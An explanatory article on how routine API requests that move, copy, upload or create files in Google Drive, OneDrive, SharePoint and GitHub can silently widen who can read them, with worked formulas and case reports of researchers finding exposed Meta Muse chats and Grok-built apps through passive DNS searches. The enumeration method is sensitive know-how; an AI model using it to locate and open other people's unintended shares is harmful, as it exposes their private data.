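# Access and sharing changes concealed inside routine-looking API requests

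## How can a request that names no recipient change who can read a file?

Cloud storage services such as Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive record who may open each file. People usually change that record on purpose, by pressing a share button and typing a colleague's address. It can also change as a side effect of routine work, as when someone drags a spreadsheet into the team folder and the whole team can then read it. Programs can also share and move files, and AI systems that handle office work now do both on people's behalf.

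A program acts on such a service by sending an application programming interface (API) request, a message requesting an action. The request consists of an operation, such as "create" or "move", and parameters, which are named values that fill in the details. For example, according to Google's developer guide, a request to share a Google Drive file contains the file's identifier, a `type` (one user, a group, a whole domain or anyone), a `role` such as "commenter" and, for a user or a group, an `emailAddress`. Anyone who reads that request can tell who will get access to which file.

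An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and sending requests itself. Each request it sends through a tool is a tool call. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, describe the usual design as a loop in which a language model reasons about a goal, picks an action, observes the outcome and repeats until it has finished. They also point out that agents often hold broader permissions than any one task requires, and that users never see the intermediate steps of an agent's plan. A user who asks an agent to "tidy up the project files" may therefore see only that sentence and the agent's closing report.

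### Direct, inherited and link access

Two people may be able to read the same file for different reasons, and those reasons determine what happens to their access when the file moves. Microsoft's *Permission resource type*, a reference page for developers, describes the main forms of permission.

- Direct permission sits on the item itself. Somebody invited a named person or group to it.
- Inherited permission comes from a container above the item: a folder, a site, a workspace.
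- A share link is a web address that opens the item. Microsoft's ordinary links contain a token, so whoever has the address can read the file without signing in. Other links work only for listed people, and one type merely points to the file and gives nobody any new access.

Effective access is everyone who can read the item once all of this is added up and groups are expanded into their members. Microsoft explains in its documentation for an administrators' command that an item's effective permissions come from those set directly on it and those inherited from its ancestors. A link counts as a direct permission on the item it opens, although nobody can list the people who have the link.

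### A formula for who can read an item

Suppose that inheritance only ever adds readers and never removes any. Write D(o) for the set of people with direct permission on an item o, parent(o) for the folder that contains it, and E(o) for its effective access. Then

E(o) = D(o) ∪ E(parent(o))

where ∪ joins two sets and counts anyone who is in both only once. The parent folder has a parent of its own, so the rule repeats up the hierarchy. A file's readers are the people with direct permission on the file, on its folder, on the folder above that, and so on to the top.

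Google Drive comes close to this model. Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access* states that access to a folder means at least the same level of access to everything below it, except for folders with limited access. Only the owner (in a shared drive, the organizers) and people added directly can open a limited-access folder, so the second half of the formula does not apply to it. Another exception is being phased out. According to Google's *Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions* (2025), the company stopped letting people restrict single files inside a shared folder on 22 September 2025. The developer guide still offers the stricter behaviour as an option that programmers can switch on ahead of "any future mandatory enforcement", so some requests can presumably still produce a file that a reader of its folder cannot open, and for such files the formula gives too many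 readers.

The people whom a request exposes a file to are those who can read it afterwards and could not before:

exposed = E_after(o) − E_before(o)

Now let the request move the item from folder p to folder q. Direct permissions stay as they were, so D(o) is the same before and after, and only parent(o) changes. Substituting gives

gained = E(q) − (D(o) ∪ E(p))

lost = E(p) − (D(o) ∪ E(q))

The agent supplies q and the identifier of o, and the rest of the right-hand side comes from the service's own records. The same request can therefore expose a file to nobody on Monday and to four thousand people on Tuesday if an administrator has widened access to the folder in between.

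### Twelve files, one folder

Take twelve files. The same 3 people have direct permission on each, and the folder where the files now sit adds nobody else. An agent moves them into a folder that 40 people can read, 2 of whom are among the 3. For each file it sends a request like this one, which follows the form that Microsoft documents for OneDrive and SharePoint:

```
PATCH /me/drive/items/{item-id}
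{ "parentReference": { "id": "{new-parent-folder-id}" } }
```

The request contains two identifiers, one for the file and one for the folder. Under the additive rule, each file gains 40 − 2 = 38 readers and ends with 3 + 38 = 41. Across twelve files, that adds 12 × 38 = 456 reader-file pairs.

If the 3 people instead had no direct permission and could read the files only through the old folder, D(o) is empty. The 38 newcomers still gain access, but the one person who cannot read the new folder loses access.

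| | The 3 have direct permission | The 3 read through the old folder only |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of each file before | 3 | 3 |
| Readers of each file after | 41 | 40 |
| Gained per file | 38 | 38 |
| Lost per file | 0 | 1 |
| New reader-file pairs | 456 | 456 |

The two columns have identical requests and the same readers beforehand, and differ only in where each permission comes from. Drive has a field that records whether a permission is inherited. Microsoft has a comparable field, but OneDrive for Business and SharePoint do not return it, so a program that relies on the field there cannot tell which column applies. Counting readers before and after is no substitute, because it gives only the net change. In the second column the total rises by 37, although 38 people gained access and 1 lost it.

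There is some evidence that Google Drive behaves like the second column. Hawksey (2024), in *Moving My Drive files to a Shared Drive and retaining permissions*, quotes Google's documentation, according to which a file moved into a shared drive (one owned by an organisation rather than a person) keeps the permissions set directly on it but loses those inherited from its old folder. He tested this with a command-line tool for administrators and got the documented result. This is only one user's test of one kind of move, from a personal drive to a shared one.

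The figure of 456 counts only who can read the files, but the move may also give more power to the 2 people who could already read them. In an example from Google's guide, a file's user becomes a "writer" because the new folder grants that role. The figure also covers only the moment of the move. E(q) follows the folder's membership from then on, so if somebody adds another person to the folder next month, that person gets access to all twelve files through a request that contains a person's address but mentions no file. According to Google's 2025 notice, an owner can stop editors from sharing a file, but if the owner puts the file into a shared folder, later changes to the folder's access now apply to the file no matter who makes them. Previously, they applied only when the file's owner made them.

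A request can also move a folder instead of a single file, and Google then recalculates permissions for everything nested inside it. If the twelve files had been in their own subfolder, with no additional readers, one request with two identifiers would have produced all 456 pairs.

The same applies to Google Drive, whose equivalent request has `addParents` and `removeParents` parameters that hold folder identifiers. Google's *Method* page for version 2 of that request lists nineteen query parameters, and none of them identifies a reader. The only one with "permissions" in its name controls what the response includes.

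The reply is no more informative than the request. In Microsoft's example, the service returns a success code with the file's identifier, name and new location. A person who makes the equivalent move on Drive's website gets more information. *How to Move Files in Google Drive*, a tutorial from the training company CustomGuide, describes a notice, shown when either folder is shared, that some people could gain or lose access. An agent relying on the kind of reply Microsoft documents would have to look up the file's permissions separately.

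The service allows the move because its authorisation check concerns the caller. For a delegated app, meaning one that acts for a signed-in user, Microsoft lists `Files.ReadWrite` as the least privileged permission that allows a move. That requirement is the same regardless of the 38 people who gain access. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes the same gap in agents that answer questions in shared chat channels. An agent with a finance chief's access can legitimately fetch salary data and post it where a junior analyst reads it, because the system checked the finance chief's access but not the analyst's. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for this sort of check, and his cases concern what agents write rather than where they put files, but the same reasoning applies to the move.

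### Four sources of unannounced access

Moving a file is the clearest case because the formula covers it completely. Access can also change in other ways without any mention of sharing, and there are four sources of such changes in all.

- The destination's permissions: an item that arrives in a folder, site or project becomes readable to whoever can read that container.
- Omitted settings: when a request leaves out an optional parameter the service falls back on a default, and Google has a parameter named `ignoreDefaultVisibility` in Drive's copy request for callers who do not want the default audience.
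- Actions that add people as a by-product: a request with some other purpose, such as assigning work or inviting somebody to a meeting, can also let that person read the material attached to it.
- Credentials issued or extended: a request creates or widens something that works like a key, such as the token inside a share link, and whoever holds the key can read the data.

In the formula, a destination changes access through parent(o), while defaults and by-products usually add people to D(o) or to the direct permissions of some container higher up. Credentials fit the formula least well because it is based on a list of people, and an app with a token or a stranger with a forwarded link may not appear on any list.

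### Two levels of concealment

"Concealed" can mean two different things here, and they call for different remedies.

At the shallower level, the user's instruction seems harmless, but the agent's call explicitly shares a file. For example, a user might tell an agent to make sure the auditors have what they need. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark that tests the safety of agents over long tasks, includes a `share_file` tool that takes a file, a recipient and a permission, either "view" or "edit". The benchmark's rules can require a manager's approval before a file goes outside the organisation. The user may not have foreseen the sharing, but anyone who inspects the call will see it, and a simple rule can stop it.

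When an access change is more deeply concealed, the API call doesn't show it. "Tidy up the project files" becomes a series of moves, and a reviewer who reads each one carefully will see only identifiers. A rule attached to the sharing tool would not run, because the moves don't use that tool.

Software that grades agents' actions has to deal with the same difference. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, wrote a program to score how serious an agent's actions were in a simulated office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive. Among other things, the program has to establish whether an action reached another party. For sending an email or creating a calendar event, it checks the call's arguments, which include the recipients. For tools that refer to an existing event by its identifier, it has to look up the stored event. The program also gives each tool a fixed label for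 whether it expands somebody's privileges, and `share_file` is always labelled as doing so. A fixed label would not suit moving a file, which may expose it to thousands of people or to none, depending on the folder.

A log of tool calls is enough to find exposures at the shallower level. At the deeper level, an investigator also needs the permissions on the file, the old folder and the new folder at the time of the call. The agent's own account can't replace those records. *BLINDSPOT* does not count a statement such as "I shared the report" as evidence that sharing occurred, and checks the executed call and the resulting state of the environment. When the call moves a file, only the resulting state shows who can read it.

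The four sources do not correspond exactly to the levels. A destination's permissions do not appear in the call. An omitted setting is almost as hard to see, although a reviewer who knows the service's default can notice that it is missing. When access is a by-product of another action, the call often names the person, but as an attendee or assignee, never as a reader. The visibility of credentials depends on the service. A request to create a link is easy to recognize, but a token returned in the reply to some other request is visible only to someone who reads the reply.

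## What happens to access when a file is uploaded, moved or copied?

When a file is uploaded, moved or copied into a shared folder, people who can read the folder can usually read the file too. A moved file keeps its direct permissions, a copy may not keep the original's, and a new upload has hardly any yet. Google Drive and Microsoft's two file services (OneDrive for a person's own files, SharePoint for team sites) broadly work this way, with exceptions that matter when an agent handles the files.

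### Uploading

A program that creates a file in Drive names the folder in a field called `parents`:

```
POST /drive/v3/files
{ "name": "salary-review.xlsx", "parents": ["{folder-id}"] }
```

According to Google's *Drive API . files*, an older reference for programmers, a file created without a `parents` value goes into the user's My Drive, the personal area of an account. Google cites the top level of My Drive as an example of a private folder, so omitting the field is usually safer, except where an organisation makes new uploads visible to all its members by default. If `parents` specifies a folder, anyone who can read that folder can open the file as soon as it arrives.

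An uploaded file's own record may not show who can read it. Google includes the `permissions` list in that record only if the requesting user can share the file, and omits it for anything in a shared drive. An agent checking who can read its upload has to send a second request for the permissions.

Microsoft Graph, the API for OneDrive and SharePoint, takes the folder as part of the web address:

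```
PUT /me/drive/items/{parent-id}:/{filename}:/content
```

The rest of the request is the file. Items in both services inherit permissions from the folders above them, so anyone who can read the folder can read the upload.

In April 2026, Google released a developer preview of a server that connects AI applications to Google Drive through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving agents tools. An agent connected to the server can search a user's files, read them and create new ones.

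An upload can also replace the content of an existing file. Google's update request can change a file's metadata, its content or both, and it stores new content as a new revision of the same file. Suppose an agent replaces last year's headcount with this year's salaries in a file with 41 readers. All 41 can now read the salaries, but the formula for exposed readers gives zero because it doesn't include the item's content.

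### Moving a file between folders

Drive has no separate operation for moving. A program updates the file and specifies one folder to add and one to remove:

```
PATCH /drive/v3/files/{file-id}?addParents={new-folder-id}&removeParents={old-folder-id}
```

Drive used to let a file sit in several folders at once. Google no longer supports this and tells programmers to use shortcuts instead, which point to a file without moving it.

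Google's *Moving content from Drive shared folders* sets out the rule with a small example. Users A and B have direct permission on a file in folder X, and A and C can read folder X. Somebody moves the file to folder Y. Afterwards A, B and D can read it and C cannot. The example is loosely worded, but D's access most likely comes from folder Y. In the notation of the formula, D(o) = {A, B}, E(X) = {A, C} and E(Y) = {D}, so

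gained = {D} − {A, B, C} = {D}

lost = {A, C} − {A, B, D} = {C}

User A could read the file for two reasons, and the move removed only one of them.

Roles can change too, in either direction. An older Google guide describes a user who can edit a file because of the folder it is in. If the file moves to a folder where that user has only the "reader" role, they can no longer edit it.

Someone with edit access can move a file they don't own, as long as the owner has left on the setting that lets editors change permissions and share. After the warning on Drive's website, they also get a chance to undo the move. Google says the warning is meant to keep people from accidentally removing others' access, which is the opposite risk from exposing the file to new readers. Google also recommends that organisations with many shared folders give most users view access only, so that they cannot add or remove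 files, and teach people to add shortcuts instead of moving things. An agent could easily use shortcuts too. If a user wants the budget to be "in" the project folder, a shortcut will often be enough, and the budget itself stays where it was.

### Moving into a shared drive

By default, all members of a shared drive can view everything in it. According to Google's *How file access works in shared drives*, a file moved into the drive keeps only its direct permissions, a rule that Hawksey tested.

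According to Google's *Move files & folders into shared drives*, a subfolder that moves with its parent folder continues to inherit the parent's permissions, but a subfolder moved on its own loses the permissions it inherited. An agent that moves a project's top folder may therefore leave different people with access than one that moves the subfolders one at a time, even though the files end up in the same drive.

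When someone moves a whole folder, according to Google, people who had Editor access to it become "Content managers", a role that can share folders with others unless a manager has blocked it. All members of the drive can also view the folder's contents, including files that the owner had hidden from people who could read the old folder. Google has since converted such hidden files to a newer setting, described below, and its help page does not make clear whether they stay hidden after this kind of move.

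Because moving a folder can change access so broadly, Google allows it only for people with Manager access to both locations. Single files are less protected. By default, users can move only files they own, but an administrator can also let them move files on which they are Editors. These limits apply to the user, so an agent running on a Manager's account can move folders too.

Some items can't be moved, such as files owned by someone outside the organisation. Google leaves a shortcut to each in the new location and puts the original in its owner's My Drive. Anyone who could read such a file only through the old folder presumably loses access, even though the agent's request didn't single out that file. Google refuses the whole move once the unmovable items reach 25 items or 10 per cent of the total, whichever is smaller. In a folder with 200 items the limit is 20, so up to 19 files could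 end up somewhere the request did not mention.

### Permissions that wait

The managers of a shared drive can forbid sharing with outsiders, but this doesn't delete any permissions. According to Google, if an outsider has direct permission on a file and the drive's settings then change to block outsiders, that person can't open the file. If the settings change back, the person regains access.

The additive formula needs a filter to handle this. Write P(s) for everyone whom the settings of shared drive s allow in. Then, for a file in that drive,

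E(o) = (D(o) ∪ E(parent(o))) ∩ P(s)

where ∩ keeps only people who are in both sets. Now suppose somebody moves the file out to folder q in My Drive. The drive's settings stop applying and the filter disappears, so E(o) becomes D(o) ∪ E(q). The people who gain access then include

D(o) − P(s)

which is everyone whose direct permission the drive had been blocking.

Say a company once shared a contract directly with an outside consultant and later put it into a drive that bars outsiders. An agent clearing out that drive moves the contract to an employee's private folder. The consultant could then read the contract again, unless some wider rule in the organisation still blocks her, even though she isn't a member of the drive, a reader of the new folder or named in the request. Google doesn't describe this exact case, but it says that a file's original sharing settings take effect when the file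 leaves the drive, and that some users might gain access.

In an example from Google, a whole sales team can view a file through its shared drive, and five members also have direct Editor access. When the file is moved out of the drive, most of the team loses access, but those five keep their Editor access.

Removing a person from a shared drive also ends their access to files in the drive that somebody had shared with them directly. This is one more exception to the additive rule, and it works in the other direction, since the rule alone would have left those direct permissions in place.

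### Folders with limited access

An owner may want to keep payroll files inside a department's shared folder without the whole department reading them. Google Drive once let owners do this file by file. It now relies on limited-access folders, which do not inherit permissions from the folders above them. Google made these folders generally available in February 2025 and set out a timetable for ending the older method (Google, 2025). In September 2025, it removed the older method from the sharing menu. From 8 October 2025, Google was due to apply limited access also to items whose owners had stopped editors from sharing them.

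According to the announcement, the new behaviour would apply to all requests sent by programs from February 2026. Until then, programmers could try it early with the `enforceExpansiveAccess` parameter. Google deprecated that parameter on 25 February 2026 and told programmers to use limited-access folders instead. The release note does not state that enforcement had begun, but Google would have had little reason to deprecate the parameter otherwise. If enforcement has begun, requests can no longer create files that someone who can read the containing folder cannot open, and the additive formula fits My Drive better than it did in 2025.

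A single field controls whether a folder inherits:

```
PATCH /drive/v3/files/{folder-id}
{ "inheritedPermissionsDisabled": false }
```

The value `true` turns limited access on, and `false` lets in everyone who can read the parent folder. For example, a limited-access folder holds twelve files and has 3 direct readers, and its parent folder has 40 readers, including 2 of those 3. Setting the value to `false` exposes each file to 38 more people, which adds 456 reader-file pairs, as many as moving the twelve files did. The files stay where they are, and the only ID in the request is the folder's. Owners and organizers can change this setting, and in My Drive editors can too if the folder's `writersCanShare` field is true.

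Limited access hides a folder's contents but not its name. People who can read the surrounding folder still see the restricted one, greyed out, so an agent that names it "Redundancies, March" may reveal sensitive information to them. The permission records list each of these people with the role `reader`, and a second field, `view`, has the value `metadata` to show that they cannot open the contents. A program that counts everyone with the `reader` role will therefore report too many readers.

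Google's *Migration update on restricted access items* (2026) announced that the company would automatically convert all older restricted items to limited access, with no change in who could see them. That holds only at the moment of conversion. According to the 2025 announcement, sharing or unsharing the parent folder later would no longer affect a converted item. This matters most when someone is removed from a folder. If an administrator removes a departing contractor from a project folder, the contractor keeps any direct access to a converted file inside it.

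The University of Michigan's *Migration update for legacy restricted access files in Google Drive* states that people who can read only the parent folder can't see converted files, whereas they see limited-access folders greyed out. It also states that once someone removes limited access from a converted file, nobody can restore it on the file itself; the file has to go into a limited-access folder. An agent that removes the restriction because it looks unusual therefore can't undo its mistake by reversing the setting.

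For new files, Google suggests creating an intermediate folder, setting limited access on it and then moving the file inside. If an agent puts the file in the new folder before restricting that folder, everyone who can read the surrounding folder can open the file until the restriction is set.

Deleting a folder tree can also move limited-access folders inside it. In My Drive, limited-access folders owned by other people move to their owners' My Drive. In a shared drive, limited-access folders may move to the top level instead, depending on the role of the person deleting the tree and whether that person has access to them.

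### Copying

A Drive copy request needs only the original's identifier:

```
POST /drive/v3/files/{file-id}/copy
```

If a copy request doesn't specify a folder in `parents`, Google places the copy in the original's folder, provided the user can see that folder, whereas an upload without `parents` goes to My Drive. A user who asks for "my own copy to experiment with" may therefore get a second file that the whole project team can read.

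According to Google, a copied file still inherits permissions from its parent folders when `ignoreDefaultVisibility` is set. A programmer who sets the parameter to keep a copy private therefore also has to choose a private folder. Google's reference for the copy request does not state whether direct permissions on the original carry over to the copy.

Drive can copy individual files but not folders. Setting a file's `copyRequiresWriterPermission` field stops readers and commenters from copying it. If the field isn't set, someone with read-only access can copy the file into their own folder. Anyone who can read that folder can then read the copy, even though the original's owner never gave the person who copied it permission to share.

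According to Microsoft's *driveItem copy*, a copied file in OneDrive or SharePoint keeps none of the original's permissions and inherits those of the destination folder. In the earlier example, twelve files with 3 direct readers each were moved into a folder that 40 people can read, and the additive rule left each file with 41 readers. If the files were copied instead, each copy would have 40 readers, because the one direct reader who can't open the folder couldn't open the copy. In either case, 38 more people can read the content.

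The originals still have 3 readers each, and their permissions have not changed. Someone who suspects a leak and inspects the originals will find no sign of one. Removing a reader from an original also doesn't remove that person from the copy.

A copy may also include earlier versions of the file. If the `includeAllVersionHistory` parameter in Microsoft's copy request does what its name suggests, people who can read the destination folder can open earlier drafts, perhaps with figures that somebody deleted before sharing. Microsoft lists a known issue in which the service ignores this parameter if the request also renames the file, so two copy requests that differ only in a new file name may give the same readers different amounts of history.

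### Why access depends on a pointer to the folder

It may seem careless to let a change of folder decide who can read a file. The design has good reasons behind it, and Google engineers have described them. Pang, Cáceres, Burrows and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, present the system that checks permissions for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other Google services. It stores short statements that relate an object to a user, a group or another object. In simplified form, three of them might be:

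```
doc:readme   viewer   user:10
doc:readme   parent   folder:A
folder:A     viewer   group:eng
```

The second statement names no readers. A single rule for all documents defines a document's viewers as the people listed as its viewers, its editors, and the viewers of its parent folder. The system applies that rule to these statements and works out that every engineer can read the document. Moving the document replaces `folder:A` with another folder in the second statement, and the same rule then gives a different set of readers.

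The alternative would be to list every reader on every file. Pang and colleagues argue that storing such relationships separately for each object is wasteful and makes it hard to change them across all objects. Google allows a single folder move into a shared drive to include up to 100,000 items. If the drive has 4,000 members, listing each of them on each item would take 400 million entries, and every new member would add another 100,000. With pointers, the service can update the folder's position and use the rule to determine who can read each item.

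Pointers also make it easier to check whether one person can open a file than to list everyone who can. The service must check a person's access each time they click on a file, and Zanzibar is built to do this millions of times a second. Listing everyone with access means following each pointer and expanding each group. Zanzibar has a separate operation for this, because reading back the stored statements would return only the pointers.

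Moving a file into a folder can also expose it to someone who has just lost access to that folder. In an example from the Zanzibar paper, Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to move new documents into it. If the system checks Bob's access against an outdated copy of the folder's permissions, Bob can read the new documents. Zanzibar prevents this by keeping changes in order and checking access against permissions at least as recent as the content. An agent told to prepare a folder for confidential work may well send these two requests in quick succession. On a service without Zanzibar's guarantee, the removed person could still read the new documents even if the agent sent the requests in the right order.

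### The rules side by side

The table assumes that no limited-access setting or drive-wide restriction intervenes.

| Service | Operation | Direct permissions kept | Access inherited | What the request shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | Upload into a folder | None to keep | Folder's readers | Folder identifier in `parents` |
| Google Drive | Replace a file's content | All | Unchanged | File identifier and new content |
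| Google Drive | Move within My Drive | Yes | New folder's readers | Folder identifiers in `addParents` and `removeParents` |
| Google Drive | Move into a shared drive | Yes | Drive's members | Folder or drive identifiers |
| Google Drive | Move out to My Drive | Yes, including any the drive was blocking | New folder's readers | Folder identifiers |
| Google Drive | Copy | Not stated by Google | Readers of the chosen folder, or of the original's folder if none is chosen | Folder identifier in `parents`, or nothing |
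| Google Drive | Turn off limited access | Yes | Readers of the folder above | `inheritedPermissionsDisabled`, but no readers |
| OneDrive and SharePoint | Upload into a folder | None to keep | Folder's readers | Folder identifier in the web address |
| OneDrive and SharePoint | Move | Yes, if the additive rule holds | New folder's readers | Folder identifier in `parentReference` |
| OneDrive and SharePoint | Copy | No | Destination folder's readers | Folder identifier in `parentReference` |

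## When does leaving a setting out make something public?

Who can read a new item can depend on a setting the request leaves out, as well as on the destination folder. If a program doesn't choose an audience, the service applies its default visibility, which may allow access to the creator alone, everyone in an organisation or the whole internet.

Write v for an audience that the request sets and d for the default. A new item o then starts with these direct permissions:

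D(o) = v if the request sets an audience

D(o) = d if it does not

The value of d may come from the service's rules, an administrator's settings or the code of the tool the agent uses. Any of these can change while the request stays the same.

### Creating a code repository

GitHub hosts repositories, which are folders of program code with a record of every change. Developers also put configuration files, test data and sometimes passwords in them. In GitHub's documentation for version 3.9 of Enterprise Server, an edition that organisations run on their own machines, a request to create a repository for an organisation needs only a name:

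```
POST /orgs/{org}/repos
{ "name": "salary-model" }
```

An optional field called `private` has the default value `false`, so this request creates a public repository. On a company's own server, that presumably means a repository open to whoever can reach the server, which may be the staff or may be the whole internet. A caller who wants a private one has to ask for it:

```
POST /orgs/{org}/repos
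{ "name": "salary-model", "private": true }
```

An agent's credentials can also limit it to creating public repositories. An OAuth token lets an app act on a user's account within stated limits, called scopes. According to newer GitHub documentation, an app can create a public repository with either the `public_repo` or the `repo` scope, but it needs `repo` to create a private one. Security advice generally favours the narrowest scope that will do the job, but an agent with only `public_repo` can't keep the code it publishes private. If it asks for a private repository, GitHub should refuse. If it then tries again without the `private` field, the request would succeed and make the code public. This sequence is deduced from the scope rules and is not a reported incident.

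Agents usually call a tool that builds the web request for them, and the tool may have a default of its own. One example is *gh_repos_create* (2021), a function for the programming language R that creates GitHub repositories and sets `private` to `TRUE` unless the caller changes it:

```
gh_repos_create("acme/salary-model")
```

This call also contains only a name, but it creates a private repository. The function fills in the visibility field before the request reaches GitHub, so GitHub's default never applies. A reviewer who knows GitHub's default but not the function's would wrongly expect the repository to be public. That mistake is harmless here, but a tool could also turn a private default into a public one. The function returns no useful value either, so the result doesn't show whether the new repository is public or private.

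### Organisation-wide defaults in Google Drive

In Google Drive, the default depends on the account, because some organisations make new uploads visible to all their members. The shortest request that triggers this again has only a name:

```
POST /drive/v3/files
{ "name": "salary-review.xlsx" }
```

The file goes into My Drive, which looks like the cautious choice. Only the user can read it on a personal account, but in an organisation with 4,000 accounts and the wider default, 3,999 colleagues can read it too. A programmer who tests an agent on a personal account would not see this wider access.

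A caller can opt out for a single request:

```
POST /drive/v3/files?ignoreDefaultVisibility=true
{ "name": "salary-review.xlsx" }
```

Google lists this parameter for creating and copying files but not for updating them, so a program that omits it can't correct the mistake by adding it to a later update. Someone would have to remove the organisation's access from the file separately.

Google's permission records also distinguish between being allowed to open a file and being able to find it. The `allowFileDiscovery` field determines whether people can find the file through search, and it applies only to permissions for a whole domain or for anyone. If it is off, the 3,999 colleagues are allowed to open the salary review but need its address first, whereas if it is on, any of them may come across the file by searching for "salary". Effective access is the same either way, but somebody is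 far more likely to read the file when the field is on.

According to the same reference, Google allows an expiry date only on permissions for a user or a group. Access for a whole domain or for anyone therefore continues until somebody removes it.

### How strangers find a link

A share link also needs an audience, and a common choice is "anyone with the link". Only the secrecy of the address then protects what is shared, and the address can spread without anybody forwarding it. People who were never sent the link can therefore gain access, although the phrase suggests otherwise.

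Search engines are one way a shared page can become public. IlSoftware.it's *Meta sospende funzione Muse* reports that in July 2025 OpenAI withdrew an option that had made shared ChatGPT conversations searchable on Google. A month later, more than 370,000 links to conversations with Grok, Elon Musk's AI assistant, turned up in search indexes. A website can use a file called `robots.txt` to ask search engines not to crawl its pages, but they don't have to comply.

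Another route is the domain name system (DNS), which translates names that people can read into the numerical addresses of servers. When someone opens a page, their device looks up the hostname, the part of the web address that identifies the server. It does not look up the path, the part that comes after the hostname. Compare two ways of building a share link:

```
{random-words}.apps.example/
apps.example/{random-words}
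```

The DNS lookup for the first includes the secret words because they are in the hostname, while the lookup for the second contains only `apps.example`.

IlSoftware.it explains that passive DNS services collect such lookups from network sensors and from resolvers, the servers that carry out lookups for users. The services keep a history of hostnames, their numerical addresses and when each match was visible. Security teams use these histories to trace phishing campaigns and malicious servers. Subscribers can also search them by pattern, so a search for every name ending in `.apps.example` returns the secret words in the first kind of link.

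One lookup recorded by passive DNS is enough to make a link discoverable, and that lookup could come from the creator checking that the page works, before they have sent the link to anybody. Passive DNS doesn't record every visit, because a device may already have the answer stored from an earlier one or may use a resolver that the service doesn't observe.

### Meta's Muse

Claroc, a security company, showed how well this works in October 2026. It studied Muse, an AI agent that Meta had launched the month before. When a user asked Muse to share a conversation, the agent published a page that anyone with the link could open without signing in. The hostname combined the conversation's title with a random identifier:

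```
{conversation-title}-{random-id}.cf.metaaiusercontent.com
```

Claroc ran its main checks on 7 and 8 October. It searched a commercial passive DNS service for names in this form and found more than 6,800. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links*, the researchers had expected finding them to be hard work, but reported that "It took one query." They then opened a few hundred links. Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* states in a subheading that they accessed all 6,800 conversations, but IBTimes UK gives that number only for the links they found.

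The pages that Claroc opened included a small business's loan application, a bank fraud alert with part of an account number, and a marketing company's internal revenue review. One user had shared notes for a confidential call about an executive job at an AI lab. These examples show that some of the 6,800 pages contained sensitive material, but not what proportion did.

The titles themselves leaked information. Claroc compared the search results to "a table of contents", because a title such as "home sale budget" reveals something before anyone opens the page. Requiring people to sign in would have protected the conversations but left their titles in the DNS records.

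Claroc reported the problem to Meta on 8 October. On 20 October, Meta confirmed that it had paused the sharing feature while it considered changes to how people could discover the links. Engadget reports that Claroc then retried a sample of links that had worked earlier and could not open them. The titles have probably remained searchable, though, because passive DNS services keep old records.

The fault lay in the design of the links. UA.News' *Claroc finds 6,800 links to Meta Muse chats* reports that Claroc studied Meta's documentation and concluded that the product was working as intended. Users who asked for a link chose to share the conversation, but they could hardly have known that its title would end up in a searchable database.

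### Four random words

In November, Claroc published a second study, this time of web apps that people had made with Grok. A user describes an app in a chat, Grok writes it, and the user can publish it at its own address ending in `grok.me`. Grok puts random words in front of that ending.

According to Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, the addresses used four random words with up to 38 bits of entropy. Entropy measures how hard something is to guess, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Thirty-eight bits therefore give

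2³⁸ = 274,877,906,944

or about 275 billion combinations. If all four words come from the same list, each contributes 9.5 bits, which corresponds to a list of about 724 words.

Many addresses were probably easier to guess than that. Punto Informatico's *Grok Build svela dati riservati (anche quelli di SpaceXSI)* describes addresses with two or more random words, which users can change. The table assumes the same 724-word list and an attacker who tries 100 addresses a second.

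| Random words | Bits | Possible addresses | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | about 524,000 | 87 minutes |
| 3 | 28.5 | about 380 million | 44 days |
| 4 | 38 | about 275 billion | 87 years |

Four random words in an address would protect one particular app quite well, since an attacker making 100 guesses a second would need about 44 years on average to find it. They offer less protection against an attacker looking for any app. Claroc found 43,601 addresses. If all of them had four random words, about one guess in 6.3 million would reach one of them, so an attacker guessing at the same rate would find one roughly every 17 or 18 hours.

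Because the words were in the hostname, the researchers could find the full addresses through a passive DNS search for names ending in `grok.me`, without guessing. Longer or stranger words would not have prevented this. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* notes that Google offers similar links but puts the random identifier in the path, which DNS lookups don't include. Claroc's co-founder Asaf Aprozper acknowledged that three other app builders, Lovable, Bolt and Replit, also create addresses that people can find through DNS records.

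### What Claroc found in the Grok apps

Claroc tested 43,551 of the addresses and found that 37,571 still led to a working app, according to Infobae's *Más de 35.000 aplicaciones creadas con Grok quedaron abiertas a cualquiera* (2026). Anyone could open 35,578 of the working apps (94.7 per cent) without signing in. The other 1,993 blocked access, although their addresses were just as easy to find. A discoverable address therefore exposed an app's contents only when the audience setting was also open.

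The 94.7 per cent figure applies to apps that left a trace in passive DNS. Private apps get fewer visitors and are therefore less likely to leave one, so the share of open apps among everything people published with Grok may be lower.

Most of the open apps were games, calculators and landing pages, whose creators may well have wanted strangers to see them. Claroc estimated that one in ten (about 3,560 apps) contained sensitive, internal or personal information. It rated about 2 per cent (roughly 710 apps) as high or critical in severity. The Russian news report *Grok Build открыл без пароля 35 578 приложений* (2026) gives a range of 650 to 800 for the one-in-ten group, but that range fits the 2 per cent group instead.

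The cases that Claroc confirmed by hand included an intensive care patient's test results and a hospital group's list of more than 3,500 employees. A Peruvian construction company's app held records of 3,784 medical examinations. One contractor's timesheet app contained the passwords for 18 accounts, some of them administrator accounts, in code that every visitor's browser downloaded. A visitor could have signed in with those passwords and gained more access than the link alone provided.

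Claroc also tested whether visitors could do more than read. TechRadar's *L'agent de programmation Grok d'Elon Musk expose des milliers d'applications* describes two apps that the researchers built for the test. The first let visitors change a shared contact list without signing in. The second asked for a Google account but admitted anyone who had one, including people outside the team, which shows that an app with a sign-in page can still be open to almost everyone.

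### Which option was already selected?

SpaceXSI, which owns Grok and was formed from the merger of Musk's SpaceX and xAI, replied that apps stay private until their creators choose to share them. Semana's *Expertos advierten comportamientos inusuales en Grok* lists the steps the company described: the user selects "Publish", reviews the sharing settings, confirms and then accepts a warning. On this account, the creator of every open app chose to make it public.

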